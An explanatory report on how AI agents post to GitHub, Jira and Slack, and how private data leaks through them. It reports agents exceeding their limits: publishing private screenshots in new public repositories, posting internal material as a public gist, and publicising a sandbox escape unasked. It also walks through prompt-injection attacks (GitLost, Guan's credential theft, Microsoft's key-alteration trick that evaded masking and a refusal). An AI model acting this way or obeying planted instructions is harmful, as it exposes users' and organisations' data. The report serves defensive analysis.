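# Permissions and outbound-data controls for AI agents that write to external services

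## How agents come to post on outside services

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work for a user. It reads files, runs commands and checks the results until the job is finished. A workflow agent does similar work, but an event starts it, such as a stranger filing a bug report, and it runs without anyone supervising. Both kinds now write to services outside the machine they run on. On GitHub, which hosts software projects in public or private repositories, they open issues (bug reports and requests) and comment on pull requests (code changes proposed for review). They also update tickets in Jira and answer messages in Slack.

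An external write is any action an agent takes that places content on a service outside its own workspace. Disclosure is an external write that gives sensitive information to people with no right to it, whether an attacker arranged it or the agent put the wrong information in a comment by mistake. Exfiltration is disclosure that an attacker deliberately causes.

The word "agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Here it means a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts the agents on GitHub by role. Triage agents label new issues and spot duplicates. Review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. CI agents run inside a project's automated build-and-test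 jobs, with access to a command line and often to passwords. Coding agents write the changes.

### From a tool call to a post

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user then creates the ticket, sends the email and updates the customer record. Tools let software carry out those steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model first requests a shell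 command that prints the file, and the program adds the file's text to the next prompt. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The prompt accumulates text as the agent works, so the agent can disclose something it read much earlier. If it prints a configuration file at step three, the file's contents are still in the prompt when the model writes a comment at step forty. Codex condenses long conversations, but the condensed version can keep the sensitive part. The basic loop does not distinguish text the agent may read from text it may post.

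Agents post on outside services by calling tools. GitHub (2026) publishes a server that offers its functions to agents as tools. The tool for commenting on an issue or pull request, `add_issue_comment`, needs four arguments: the repository's owner, its name, the issue number and the text. The model fills in all four, the server sends them to GitHub with a credential, and GitHub posts the comment. The call has the same form for public and private repositories, so it doesn't show who will be able to read the comment. GitHub's tool for gists (small files, each with its own web address) does include a "public" setting, which the model also controls. Tools for Jira and Slack work similarly, with a ticket or a channel in place of the repository.

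GitHub's server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Agents use MCP to call tools that run on separate servers. A request to comment on an issue, for example, names the tool and lists its arguments in a standard format, and any agent that follows the protocol can send it. Developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

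Codex runs its own shell command in a sandbox that can cut off network access. The sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which run on separate servers, and according to Bolin those servers are responsible for the tools' guardrails. An agent with no network access from its command line may therefore still be able to post through an MCP server.

An agent can also post without MCP. GitHub has a command-line program, `gh`, and Willison (2025) points out that a coding agent with a terminal and `gh` can do everything GitHub's MCP server offers. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, recommends `gh` for creating issues, opening pull requests and reading comments. Removing the MCP server may therefore leave an agent still able to reach GitHub through `gh`.

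How much of this a person sees varies. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, but adds that a human should always be able to refuse a call. Claude Code asks for permission by default before it runs a command or an MCP tool. A workflow agent scheduled to run overnight has nobody available to give permission.

An agent's inputs deserve as much suspicion as its outputs. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish them. Prompt injection exploits this weakness through text in the material an agent reads, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender whose hidden instructions lead the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.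 On a public GitHub project, an issue can carry the same kind of instructions, and anyone with an account can file one.

### Whose credential the agent uses

GitHub accepts a post because it comes with a valid token. Each token has a credential scope, the set of resources and actions it allows. For example, the `gist` scope lets the token's holder create and edit gists but does not by itself give access to any private repository. An agent almost always uses an existing identity rather than one designed for it, and there are four common sources for that identity.

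The simplest way for an agent to get posting access is through the user's own login. A developer signs in to `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, once through the browser, and the program saves a token in the system's credential store or, failing that, in a plain text file, according to GitHub's *gh auth login*. An agent that runs commands as that developer can then use the login too. *gh-cli*, a set of instructions for Claude Code from the security firm Trail of Bits, directs the agent to prefer this login to anonymous web requests, partly because it gives access to private repositories. The login's minimum scopes are `repo`, `read:org` and `gist`, and the user cannot remove any of them, according to GitHub's *gh-auth-refresh*. An agent that works through an ordinary `gh` login can therefore publish a gist even if its task doesn't involve gists.

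A personal access token is a string that a user generates and gives to a program in place of a password. The program can then act as that user. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* distinguishes two types. A classic token can access all the user's personal repositories and all those in organisations the user has access to. A fine-grained token can be limited to chosen repositories and to chosen permissions within them. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but they do not yet support every task. For example, they cannot be used to contribute to a public project of which the user is not a member, so some open-source contributors still need a classic token.

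An app token is issued to a GitHub App, a registered integration that an organisation installs. The app can post under its own name or on behalf of a user who has authorised it. When it posts on behalf of a user, the comment shows the user's picture with a small badge for the app. GitHub then limits the app to what both the app and the user have permission to access.

The last of the four is the workflow's temporary token. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for a repository, creates a new `GITHUB_TOKEN` for every job. The token lasts at most six hours on GitHub's own machines, and GitHub restricts it to the repository that contains the workflow. By default, it is much narrower than the other three. Jira and Slack follow the same broad pattern of user authorisations and app tokens.

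In every case, the service checks whether the token's holder may post in that place, but not where the text came from.

### Where a post can land

A sink is the place where an external write lands, such as the comment thread of one issue or one Slack channel. A sink's visibility is who can read it, whether the public, an organisation, or named people. For example, a finance team's Slack channel is visible to that team. Agents can also reach a sink in ways that people wouldn't usually call posting.

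| Outbound channel | Who can receive the content |
|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Everyone who can read the repository; for a public one, the whole internet |
| Pull requests | The same readers, who see the description and every changed line |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | The same readers, and anyone who copies the repository |
| Release files | Everyone who can read the repository and download from it |
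| Gists | Everyone if the gist is public, otherwise anyone who has the address |
| New repositories | Everyone or invited accounts only, depending on a setting at creation |
| Tickets | People with access to the project, sometimes contractors or customers |
| Chat messages | Members of the channel, sometimes guests from other companies |
| Web requests | Whoever runs the server that receives the request |
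| Links and images in a post | Whoever runs the server they point to, once a reader's browser loads them |

The last two rows need explanation. Egress is network traffic leaving the environment in which the agent runs, as when an agent downloads a code library. Even a request that only fetches something sends an address, which can carry arbitrary data in its query parameters (the part after the question mark). An image link in a comment can send data the same way without the agent ever contacting the server. The agent puts the data in the image's address, and the reader's browser, or a proxy on its behalf, requests that address when the browser displays the comment.

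The routes in the upper rows of the table can also carry stolen data. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which covers the design of the company's own workflow agents, describes how an agent influenced by an attacker could search configuration files and logs for credentials, then upload them to the web or encode them in issues, pull requests and comments. Blocking every unknown server would not stop a leak through a GitHub comment if the agent needs GitHub for its work.

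### Why a write differs from a read

When an agent reads a file it should not have read, the contents reach the agent's session and the companies that run the model and the tools. This can be harmful, but the recipients are few and usually identifiable. A post to an outside service can spread further. GitHub emails new comments to people who follow the thread, search engines index public pages, and other people's programs collect them.

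Nakibly and Babo used GitHub's API to collect every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. For comments, they used GH Archive, a third-party record of public GitHub events. The archive has large gaps. In August 2026 it held roughly 2% of the issue volume that their own crawl recorded. A given post may well be missing from GH Archive, but whoever made it has no way to find out who else was collecting that day.

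Deleting a comment removes it from the page but not from inboxes, archives or copies that other people have already made. The owner can change an exposed password, but there is no similar remedy if the comment exposed a customer's name and unpaid balance.

### The acme example

Acme, an invented company, keeps its app's code in a public repository, `acme/app`, where customers can report bugs. It keeps its billing code in a private repository, `acme/billing`, where staff also discuss particular customers' invoices in issue threads.

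A triage agent runs as a workflow in `acme/app`. When someone opens an issue, the agent reads it, looks for duplicates, adds a label and posts a comment. Many complaints about the app turn out to be billing faults, so Acme wants the agent to look in `acme/billing` as well. The workflow's temporary token only gives access to `acme/app`, so a maintainer has given the workflow a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope. This token gives the agent access to every repository the maintainer can access, and the agent's comments appear under the maintainer's name.

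Suppose a customer reports a wrong total on an invoice. The agent searches `acme/billing` and finds the cause in a thread that also names another customer and the amount that customer owes. The agent's comment should confirm the bug and say which version will fix it, but the agent could quote the thread instead. GitHub handles both comments the same way, because they use the same token, tool and sink, and the token permits both. An attacker could also pose as a customer and file the same report with an instruction to the agent hidden in it.

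Anyone who designs a control for this agent has to answer four questions. Answering one can leave the others unanswered. For example, a token that allows only comments on `acme/app` still allows a comment containing a debtor's name.

1. What can the agent read? It can read both repositories, which means private billing records and text from any stranger with a GitHub account, in the same session.
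2. What can it write? The job calls for a label and a comment. The token also covers commits, pull requests and new repositories, wherever the maintainer has those rights. GitHub's MCP server lists the same `repo` scope for reading an issue as for commenting on one, so the scope's name does not settle the matter.
3. Where does the writing land? It lands in an issue thread with public visibility. The same words in a thread on `acme/billing` would reach only people who can already read that repository.
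4. What does it contain? It may contain a version number or a customer's debt. The page as displayed is not enough to tell, because GitHub does not show HTML comments (notes in the raw text that browsers skip), while programs that fetch the raw text receive them. After filtering out routine software markers, Nakibly and Babo found hidden text of this kind in 3.4% of the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments they scanned, most of it harmless.

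## Disclosure without an attacker

Acme's triage agent could publish a customer's debt by quoting too much of a billing thread in its reply to an honest bug report. Similar accidents came to light in September 2026, when *PixelLeak*, a report by the security company Glow, described more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had put on GitHub, where anyone could open them.

### PixelLeak

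The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations and were stored in more than 900 repositories. Glow does not name the organisations, but says they include one of the world's largest technology companies, a frontier AI lab and a Fortune 500 travel company.

Every case that Glow investigated began with an ordinary request. A developer had changed how a page looked and asked the agent to show reviewers pictures of the page before and after. A person would do this in the browser by dragging the pictures into the pull request, and GitHub would store them. The agents worked from the command line, where GitHub's program `gh` could only post text, so they put the pictures in a public repository, where anyone could see them, including the reviewers.

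At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a fix to an internal billing page worked. The agent checked the page, created a public repository under the developer's GitHub username and uploaded its screenshots, which showed billing records for a utility company. The manufacturer's security team didn't notice because the agent had run on the developer's laptop and the repository was outside the manufacturer's GitHub organisation. The screenshots were still online when Glow got in touch.

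In 93% of the cases, as in this one, the images sat in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that searches only its own GitHub organisation will miss nearly all of them. Glow advises companies to start with the people who commit to their private repositories, including those who have since left. The images can still be hard to find, because an image attached to a release does not appear in the repository's list of files, and secret scanners, which read text, miss passwords in screenshots.

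About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source tool that uploads screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent found the tool and used it to get round the limits of `gh`. Gitshot's image repository is public by default, and its documentation warns against uploading passwords or internal dashboards (Antipov, 2026, *13000 скриншотов из 343 компаний оказались в открытом GitHub из-за ИИ-агентов*). More than 100 public accounts leaked internal work through gitshot. One, at a financial services firm, exposed the internal treasury console, a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client and two recorded walkthroughs of the system for moving money.

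The most complete leak was at a software vendor. In early July, agents working for several of its engineers began posting review screenshots publicly. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method for use on every development ticket as a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. One agent's bad choice would have exposed a few pictures, but once the method was in a skill, later agents followed what looked like company practice without first running into the obstacle.

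Glow also reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory, using Claude Code with the Opus 5 model. A developer working on a private version of Minesweeper asked the agent to change the colour of the header and show the result. The agent explained that "GitHub cannot render images from a private repo in a PR description" because GitHub fetches such images anonymously. It said that reviewers had to see the images and that the repository had to contain only `index.html`. It concluded that only outside hosting would meet both conditions, and created a new public repository for the two screenshots.

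Glow presents this passage as the agent's internal thought process and calls it representative of many affected organisations. But it comes from a single test, and its past tense ("so I created a new public repo") means it may be an explanation written afterwards rather than the reasoning that led to the choice. Even so, it shows that the agent knew the source was private and the new repository was public, and the agent does not describe that as a problem.

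### How far to trust the count

Glow sells security software for employees' work devices, where these leaks begin, so there is reason to look closely at its count. Its account of the findings doesn't explain how it searched for the images, and Antipov points out that Glow has released neither a full list of the organisations nor a dataset that would let others repeat the count. Glow gives the number of organisations as "over 300", while press reports by Antipov and by Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, both give 343.

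The search may have relied partly on recognisable names. Gitshot publishes its images under the tag `_gitshot`, and the agent in the laboratory chose the repository name `pr-assets`, which is also easy to search for. Such a search would miss repositories with unremarkable names, images already deleted, images on other hosts, and accounts with no visible link to an employer.

The count could also be too high. People can run gitshot themselves, so a gitshot repository does not prove that an agent decided to publish anything. A developer's side project can look like an employer's product, and a billing screen may contain made-up test data. Someone has to decide which images are "internal", and Glow gives no rule for this.

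These doubts apply much more to the total than to the behaviour. The laboratory test reproduced the behaviour, the case at the manufacturer is specific, and the workaround makes sense given what `gh` could do at the time. The total of 13,000 is the number of images that one company found and judged to be internal. It can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many screenshots agents posted safely over the same months. Glow's findings show that outsiders could open the images, but not whether any did.

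### The missing attachment feature

On 1 September 2026, four weeks before Glow published, GitHub (2026) added the missing feature to `gh`. The new `--attach` option uploads an image or video and places it in an issue, a pull request or a comment. According to the announcement, coding agents can now "show a result rather than describe it".

A private route may have been available even without the new option. On 3 August, Sheldon (2026) reported in *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments* that an undocumented GitHub upload service accepted an ordinary login token, but wasn't sure that GitHub had meant to allow this. Agendrix's *gh-attach*, an extension for `gh`, stores images in a hidden part of the repository, where only people who can read the repository can see them. Storing the images this way would arguably have met both conditions the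 laboratory agent set itself. The agent concluded too quickly that the images had to go elsewhere.

The new option does not undo the earlier leaks. Antipov notes that the existing repositories remain public and that older versions of the tools don't use the new method. A model whose training ended before September will have no information about the option unless it reads the help text. A skill that includes instructions to create a public repository will still include them until someone edits it.

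At launch, the option accepted the token from an ordinary `gh` login or a classic personal access token, but GitHub's announcement did not list the fine-grained tokens that GitHub otherwise recommends. An agent with a fine-grained token might therefore have been unable to attach files. GitHub has since loosened the checks. A version of `gh` from 23 October lets GitHub's server decide which app tokens can attach files, according to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Five days later, GitHub's *Issue artifacts are now in public preview* (2026) announced another official place for agents' output, where users can attach plans, links and HTML files to an issue.

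### Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had a similar accident inside the company. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners in April, lists several incidents involving earlier versions of the model. In one, an employee wanted a piece of code-related material, and the model posted it as a public gist "against the user's intent". The card lists this incident under recklessly leaking internal technical material, but its one-sentence description omits what the material was, how long it stayed public and which credential the model used.

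In another incident, a simulated user in a test told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded. Without being asked, it then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model in such cases was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. All the severe incidents involved early versions, before some of the company's most effective training changes, but the final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. Anthropic also admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests did not reproduce well the long sessions on a networked computer where these incidents happened. A model can therefore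 do well in pre-release testing and still publish something by accident in everyday use.

OpenAI disclosed a comparable problem on 25 September 2026, four days before Glow's report. Its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). Antipov puts the number at 53 and explains that the agents had used outside image-hosting sites for intermediate steps in their work. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the images identified real people. Pandey's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT User Images Online* reports that the company said most of the images had since been removed. A ban on creating public GitHub repositories would not have prevented these leaks, because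 the images went to other sites.

### Secrets in AI-assisted commits

Passwords and API keys in text are much easier to count than sensitive screenshots. GitGuardian sells tools for finding these secrets and scans public GitHub commits for them. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits during 2025, 34% more than in the previous year. Secrets leaked in 3.2% of commits that developers made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all 1.94 billion public commits.

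Some readers have taken this to mean that the agent caused the difference. *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with AI-generated text, states that AI coding tools "doubled the rate of secret leaks". GitGuardian is more careful and writes that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept and push.

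GitGuardian recognised Claude Code's commits, which people made with the tool's help, by a line in the commit message that credits Claude as co-author. This method would miss any commit if the developer deleted that line. The 1.5% average also includes commits that people made with other AI tools, so it does not cleanly measure what people do unaided.

Commit size could explain most of the gap. From April onwards, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as other commits, and longer commits have more room for secrets. Claude Code's leak rate per commit was about 2.1 times the average (3.2 / 1.5). Dividing by two to allow for length gives a rate per line of about 1.07 times the average. This rough calculation assumes that secrets are spread evenly over lines and applies the length ratio from April onwards to the whole year.

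The monthly figures fit this explanation reasonably well. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian reports that commit sizes had also evened out by the end of the year, although it writes on the same page that Claude Code's commits "remain consistently larger". The agent may itself be the reason the commits were long, but leaking more secrets because it writes more is a different problem from handling secrets carelessly.

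Claude Code users may also differ from other developers. According to GitGuardian, 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. If beginners leak more secrets and are more likely to use Claude Code, the gap would appear even if the tool had no effect. Project type could also contribute to the gap, since an app built on several AI services needs more API keys than a simple website.

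Claude Code's user base also changed greatly during the year, as its public commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. GitGuardian connects the fall in the leak rate with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and suggests that the model or the way people worked with it had improved. That may be right, but the rate peaked before the release, and a different mix of users could also have lowered it.

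GitGuardian's figures also don't match. Its annual rate of 3.2% means 32 leaks per 1,000 commits, but the worst month had only 31 secrets per 1,000, and an annual average can't be higher than every month in the year. GitGuardian may have filtered the two sets of figures differently, but it doesn't explain the mismatch in its methodology section.

GitGuardian's data show an association that had disappeared by December, and they don't establish that the agent caused it. A better test would compare secrets per line in the same developers' commits with and without the agent, on similar projects. The volume matters even at the human rate, because 13 secrets per 1,000 commits comes to about 28,000 secrets across the 2.16 million commits made with a single tool in one month.

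Secrets can also leak without depending on an agent's judgement. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files, which tell an agent how to connect to its tool servers, and 2,117 of them still worked when found. Popular setup guides show developers how to put a key directly into such a file, and the developer may then commit it with the rest of the project. Choosing "don't ask again" for a command that contains a secret can also save the secret in a coding agent's settings file.

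### Why agents publish by accident

PixelLeak began with a feature that was available to people in the browser but not to agents on the command line. Adding the feature removes one reason for agents to look for a workaround, but they will meet other obstacles. OpenAI's agents used public image hosts for steps in quite different tasks. Comparing the number of new public screenshot repositories before and after 1 September would show how much the missing feature mattered, but Glow does not break down its totals by date.

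The task itself also pushed the agents towards publishing, because the developer wanted pictures that the reviewers could see. If an agent tried a private location and the pictures didn't load, the pull request showed broken images, and the agent had an obvious failure to fix. Pictures in a public repository loaded, so the task looked finished, although nothing in the request tested whether people other than the reviewers could see them. A reviewer would have had to check the address of each image to notice the problem.

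Agents often don't know who can read a sink. The call that posts a comment doesn't show who can read it, and an agent that runs gitshot may never read the warning in the tool's documentation. Better information would help in such cases, but it would not have been enough in Glow's laboratory, where the agent knew it was moving pictures from a private repository to a public one. It treated "private" as the reason the images wouldn't load. The agent also needed to infer that a screenshot of a private project should stay as private as the project. Either the model has to make that inference reliably or some other part of the system has to enforce the rule.

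The accident also required permission to create something public. With a developer's `gh` login, an agent can create a public repository in a personal account, where the employer's rules may not apply. Fixing a page's layout almost never requires a new public repository, so limits on creating them would block the workaround with little effect on the job. GitGuardian describes developers who misuse personal accounts in the same way, building prototypes there with real company credentials and exposing them publicly.

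A person could also stop the agent when it tries to publish. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's advice that companies can configure most agents "not to work unattended" and should put their security teams in charge of that setting. This safeguard depends on the developer reading the request closely. A prompt to create a public repository called `pr-assets` looks harmless to someone waiting for screenshots, who may miss the word "public".

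The same thing could happen at Acme. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the invoice page in `acme/billing` and show the reviewers the result. The page contains a real customer's unpaid balance. The agent takes a screenshot, puts it in a new public repository under the developer's name and links to it from the private pull request. Tightening the triage workflow's token would not prevent this, because the agent uses the developer's own login. Secret scanning would not detect the balance, because it is in an image and isn't a password. The only trace inside Acme's GitHub organisation would be the image's URL in the pull request.

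## Disclosure steered by an attacker

The screenshots in the PixelLeak cases became public by accident. An attacker can cause the same kind of disclosure on purpose, without stealing a password or breaking into GitHub. The attacker needs only an agent that reads text the attacker wrote, has access to private data, and posts where the attacker can see it.

### Three conditions for a theft

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how an attacker could make an agent disclose private data. Their test user had connected an agent to GitHub's MCP server with a token that covered both public and private repositories, according to Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*. An issue in one of the public repositories contained instructions planted for the agent. The user only asked the agent to check the open issues, but it followed the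 planted instructions, read the private repositories and published what it found in a public pull request. The leaked material included the name of a private repository and the user's plan to relocate. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* also describes the leak through a public pull request.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison wrote that the demonstration combined the three parts of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and the ability to send information out. He had expected the danger to come from people connecting several MCP servers that each provided one of the three, but GitHub's server provided all three by itself.

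Acme's triage agent has them too, so an attacker posing as a customer could try to make it list every unpaid invoice from `acme/billing` in its public reply.

Removing any one of the three abilities would stop that theft. If the agent read only issues written by staff, the attacker would have no way to instruct it. If its token covered only `acme/app`, the attacker could still mislead the agent, but it would have no invoices to post. If it wrote its findings only in `acme/billing`, only people who can already read the invoices would see them. Each change would also stop the agent from doing part of its job.

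The abilities are also harder to remove than they look. A password in the agent's own environment counts as private data, even if the agent can read only one public repository. An image link can send data out, as in CamoLeak, a 2025 flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat covered in VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*. An attacker can also steer an agent that has nothing private to leak into making a harmful change to a project's code.

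The underlying weakness predates language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the system's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Nakibly and Babo apply the term to maintainers' agents that read issues written by outsiders. The compiler's programmers knew the missing check was on the file name, but an agent is harder to protect because any sentence it reads might redirect it.

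### GitLost

The best-documented case from 2026 involves GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub has offered as a preview since February. A team describes a job in ordinary language in a Markdown file, GitHub's tool converts the file into an Actions workflow, and an agent does the job whenever a chosen event occurs. On 6 July, *GitLost* showed how an issue in a public repository could make such an agent publish the contents of a private repository. Sasi Levi, who wrote it, leads research at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

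The workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. It gave the agent the issue's title and text and let it reply. Someone reviewing only the workflow's settings, which MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces from Noma's public test repository, would have had little reason to object. They grant read-only access to code, issues and pull requests in the workflow's own repository. The only kind of write they permit is a comment, which the agent could propose but a separate job had to post (GitHub calls these "safe outputs").

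The agent could access private code because of a second credential. It read GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server, and the researchers had given that server a token that also covered a private repository. This token was also read-only. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* documentation confirms that an agent cannot read other private repositories until someone adds a token or an app for the purpose. A further setting can then limit which repositories the agent may read, but it defaults to "all", meaning every repository the token can reach.

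The extra token does not have to appear in the workflow file either. If a team stores it under a certain reserved name, GitHub picks it up automatically. That would explain why the settings reproduced in MCP Directory include no token. An audit of workflow files alone could therefore miss the most important credential.

Noma's issue looked like a routine note from a sales executive. The agent fetched the README files of the public repository and the private one, and the workflow published both in a public comment. The agent also tried a third repository, which was public but had no README, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

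The private README held only a title and a short description of a test project, so the leak did no harm. But the workflow's controls would have let a customer list through too. As MCP Directory explains, one rule set which repositories the agent could read and another set which kinds of write it could propose. The rule for writes allowed any content, and neither rule checked where the comment's text came from.

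GitHub had defences against this sort of request, but Levi tried variations until a small change of phrasing led the model to answer. Accounts differ on which defence failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) says the model refused the request on its own but accepted it once it looked like part of an existing task. MCP Directory writes that the phrasing got past a separate job that scans proposed posts for threats. Levi's description of the model reframing its output instead of refusing fits the first account better. But the comment was posted, so if the scan was running, as MCP Directory reports, it did not block the comment.

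The settings list Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, although Expert Insights attributes the behaviour to Copilot. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the same phrasing may not work on them. But Levi needed only one variation that worked, and an attacker can also keep trying new ones.

GitHub knew about the finding before Noma published it but had not changed the code. Noma had suggested adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. In July, The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that GitHub had not added the note or replied to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reports that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure, while Noma maintained that the design flaw remained. The two reports may describe different dates. GitHub has since built a guard against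 data flowing from private to public repositories.

### The argument over who was at fault

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. MCP Directory collected comments on Noma's test issue from several developers who disagreed. They pointed out that the researchers had created the token by hand, chosen to include private repositories and then given it to an agent that answers the public. One critic quoted GitHub's documentation, which already told users to limit access to the repositories they need. Another, on the forum Hacker News, compared the setup to letting an ordinary build job access secrets while it runs on strangers' pull requests.

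MCP Directory accepts these facts but argues that a demonstration must always create the condition it tests. It thinks the important question is how many organisations have given a broad token to an agent that reacts to public issues. It guesses "more than zero", which is hard to dispute but doesn't help much in judging the risk. One token for a whole organisation is easier to manage than one for each repository, so the mistake is plausible. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the problem as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from.

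A real outsider might also have found this harder than Levi suggests. Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but the workflow started when someone assigned the issue, and MCP Directory reports that the researchers did this themselves. Where maintainers assign issues by hand, the attacker would have to wait for one of them to do so. Levi reports that other triggers worked equally well, and a workflow that runs on every new issue would not require anyone to assign it.

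In public repositories, GitHub's tools automatically restrict the agent to content above a set level of trust. MCP Directory lists this filter among the defences active at the time. The filter might let through an issue from one of the researchers' own accounts but block one from a stranger. Repeating the test from an account with no connection to the project would show whether a stranger's issue also gets through.

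The critics are right that the agent got its private access from the broad token the team added. With the default token it could not have read the private repository, so GitLost did not expose everyone who used the product. But the product did little to keep the team's mistake from becoming a public leak. The critics' comparison with build jobs also counts against GitHub, which already withholds secrets from most ordinary jobs that start from an outsider's copy of a repository. An agent given a broad token could read every repository the token covered, unless the team also knew to change a second setting. No later step checked whether private text was about to go into a public comment.

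One Hacker News commenter proposed that an agent should have only permissions that the person it is dealing with also has. This is the traditional answer to the confused deputy problem. At Acme, an agent replying to a stranger could then read only what that stranger can read. This would protect the invoices, but the agent could no longer trace a complaint to a fault in `acme/billing`.

Noma demonstrated GitLost on its own repositories. Two months after the disclosure, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported no confirmed case of anyone using the technique against a real organisation.

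### Agents that give away their own credentials

An agent in a build pipeline often has access to credentials worth stealing, even if it can't read any private repositories. The job it runs in may hold a key for the AI service, a GitHub token and passwords for cloud servers. Programs usually receive these as environment variables, which are named values the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

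In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that made three agents running in GitHub Actions disclose credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The attack planted instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments. Claude Code Security Review posted its Anthropic key and GitHub token in a comment on the pull request it was reviewing, according to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*. The attacker needed no server to receive the key, because it appeared on the same GitHub page as the planted instruction. The attack on Copilot also got past three defences.

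All three vendors paid Guan a reward. *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* (VibecodedThis) reports that none of the vendors published a security advisory or had the flaw entered in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many companies rely on those notices to learn which tools need updating, so a team with an affected workflow could easily have been unaware of the flaw.

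In June 2026 Microsoft described a related gap in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub workflows. Anthropic had foreseen that an attacker might try to make the agent print its environment variables, so when outsiders could trigger a workflow, the agent's command line ran in a sandbox with the credentials removed. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main program, and on Linux a program's environment variables can also be read as a file. In Microsoft's lab tests, planted text led the agent to open that file and find the Anthropic key.

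Microsoft's planted text got past two more safeguards. The model would normally refuse to reveal a credential, so the text disguised the request as a legitimate check. It also had the model alter the key slightly before writing it out, because GitHub masks known types of key in logs and comments. The altered key no longer matched the pattern GitHub searches for, and an attacker could easily restore the original. Microsoft's test put the key in the job's output. Depending on the workflow, an attacker could collect it from a public log or an issue comment, or through a web request.

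Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the agent from outside for an hour, which turned up nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the source code and directing its work. They reported it on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic released version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, which blocks access to the sensitive system files. The fix closes one route to the key, but a workflow that still gives an agent both strangers' text and a secret is safe only if there is no other route. Microsoft therefore advises against combining untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to act or communicate externally in one workflow.

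The problem extends beyond code hosting. In April 2026, Noma published research called GrafanaGhost, in which particular words similarly led a model to process malicious instructions it should have blocked, according to SiliconANGLE. A help-desk agent could be open to the same kind of theft. Customers write the tickets, the agent may be able to look up other customers' accounts, and its answer goes to whoever wrote in. Even if the ticket is private, an attacker who wrote it is entitled to read the reply.

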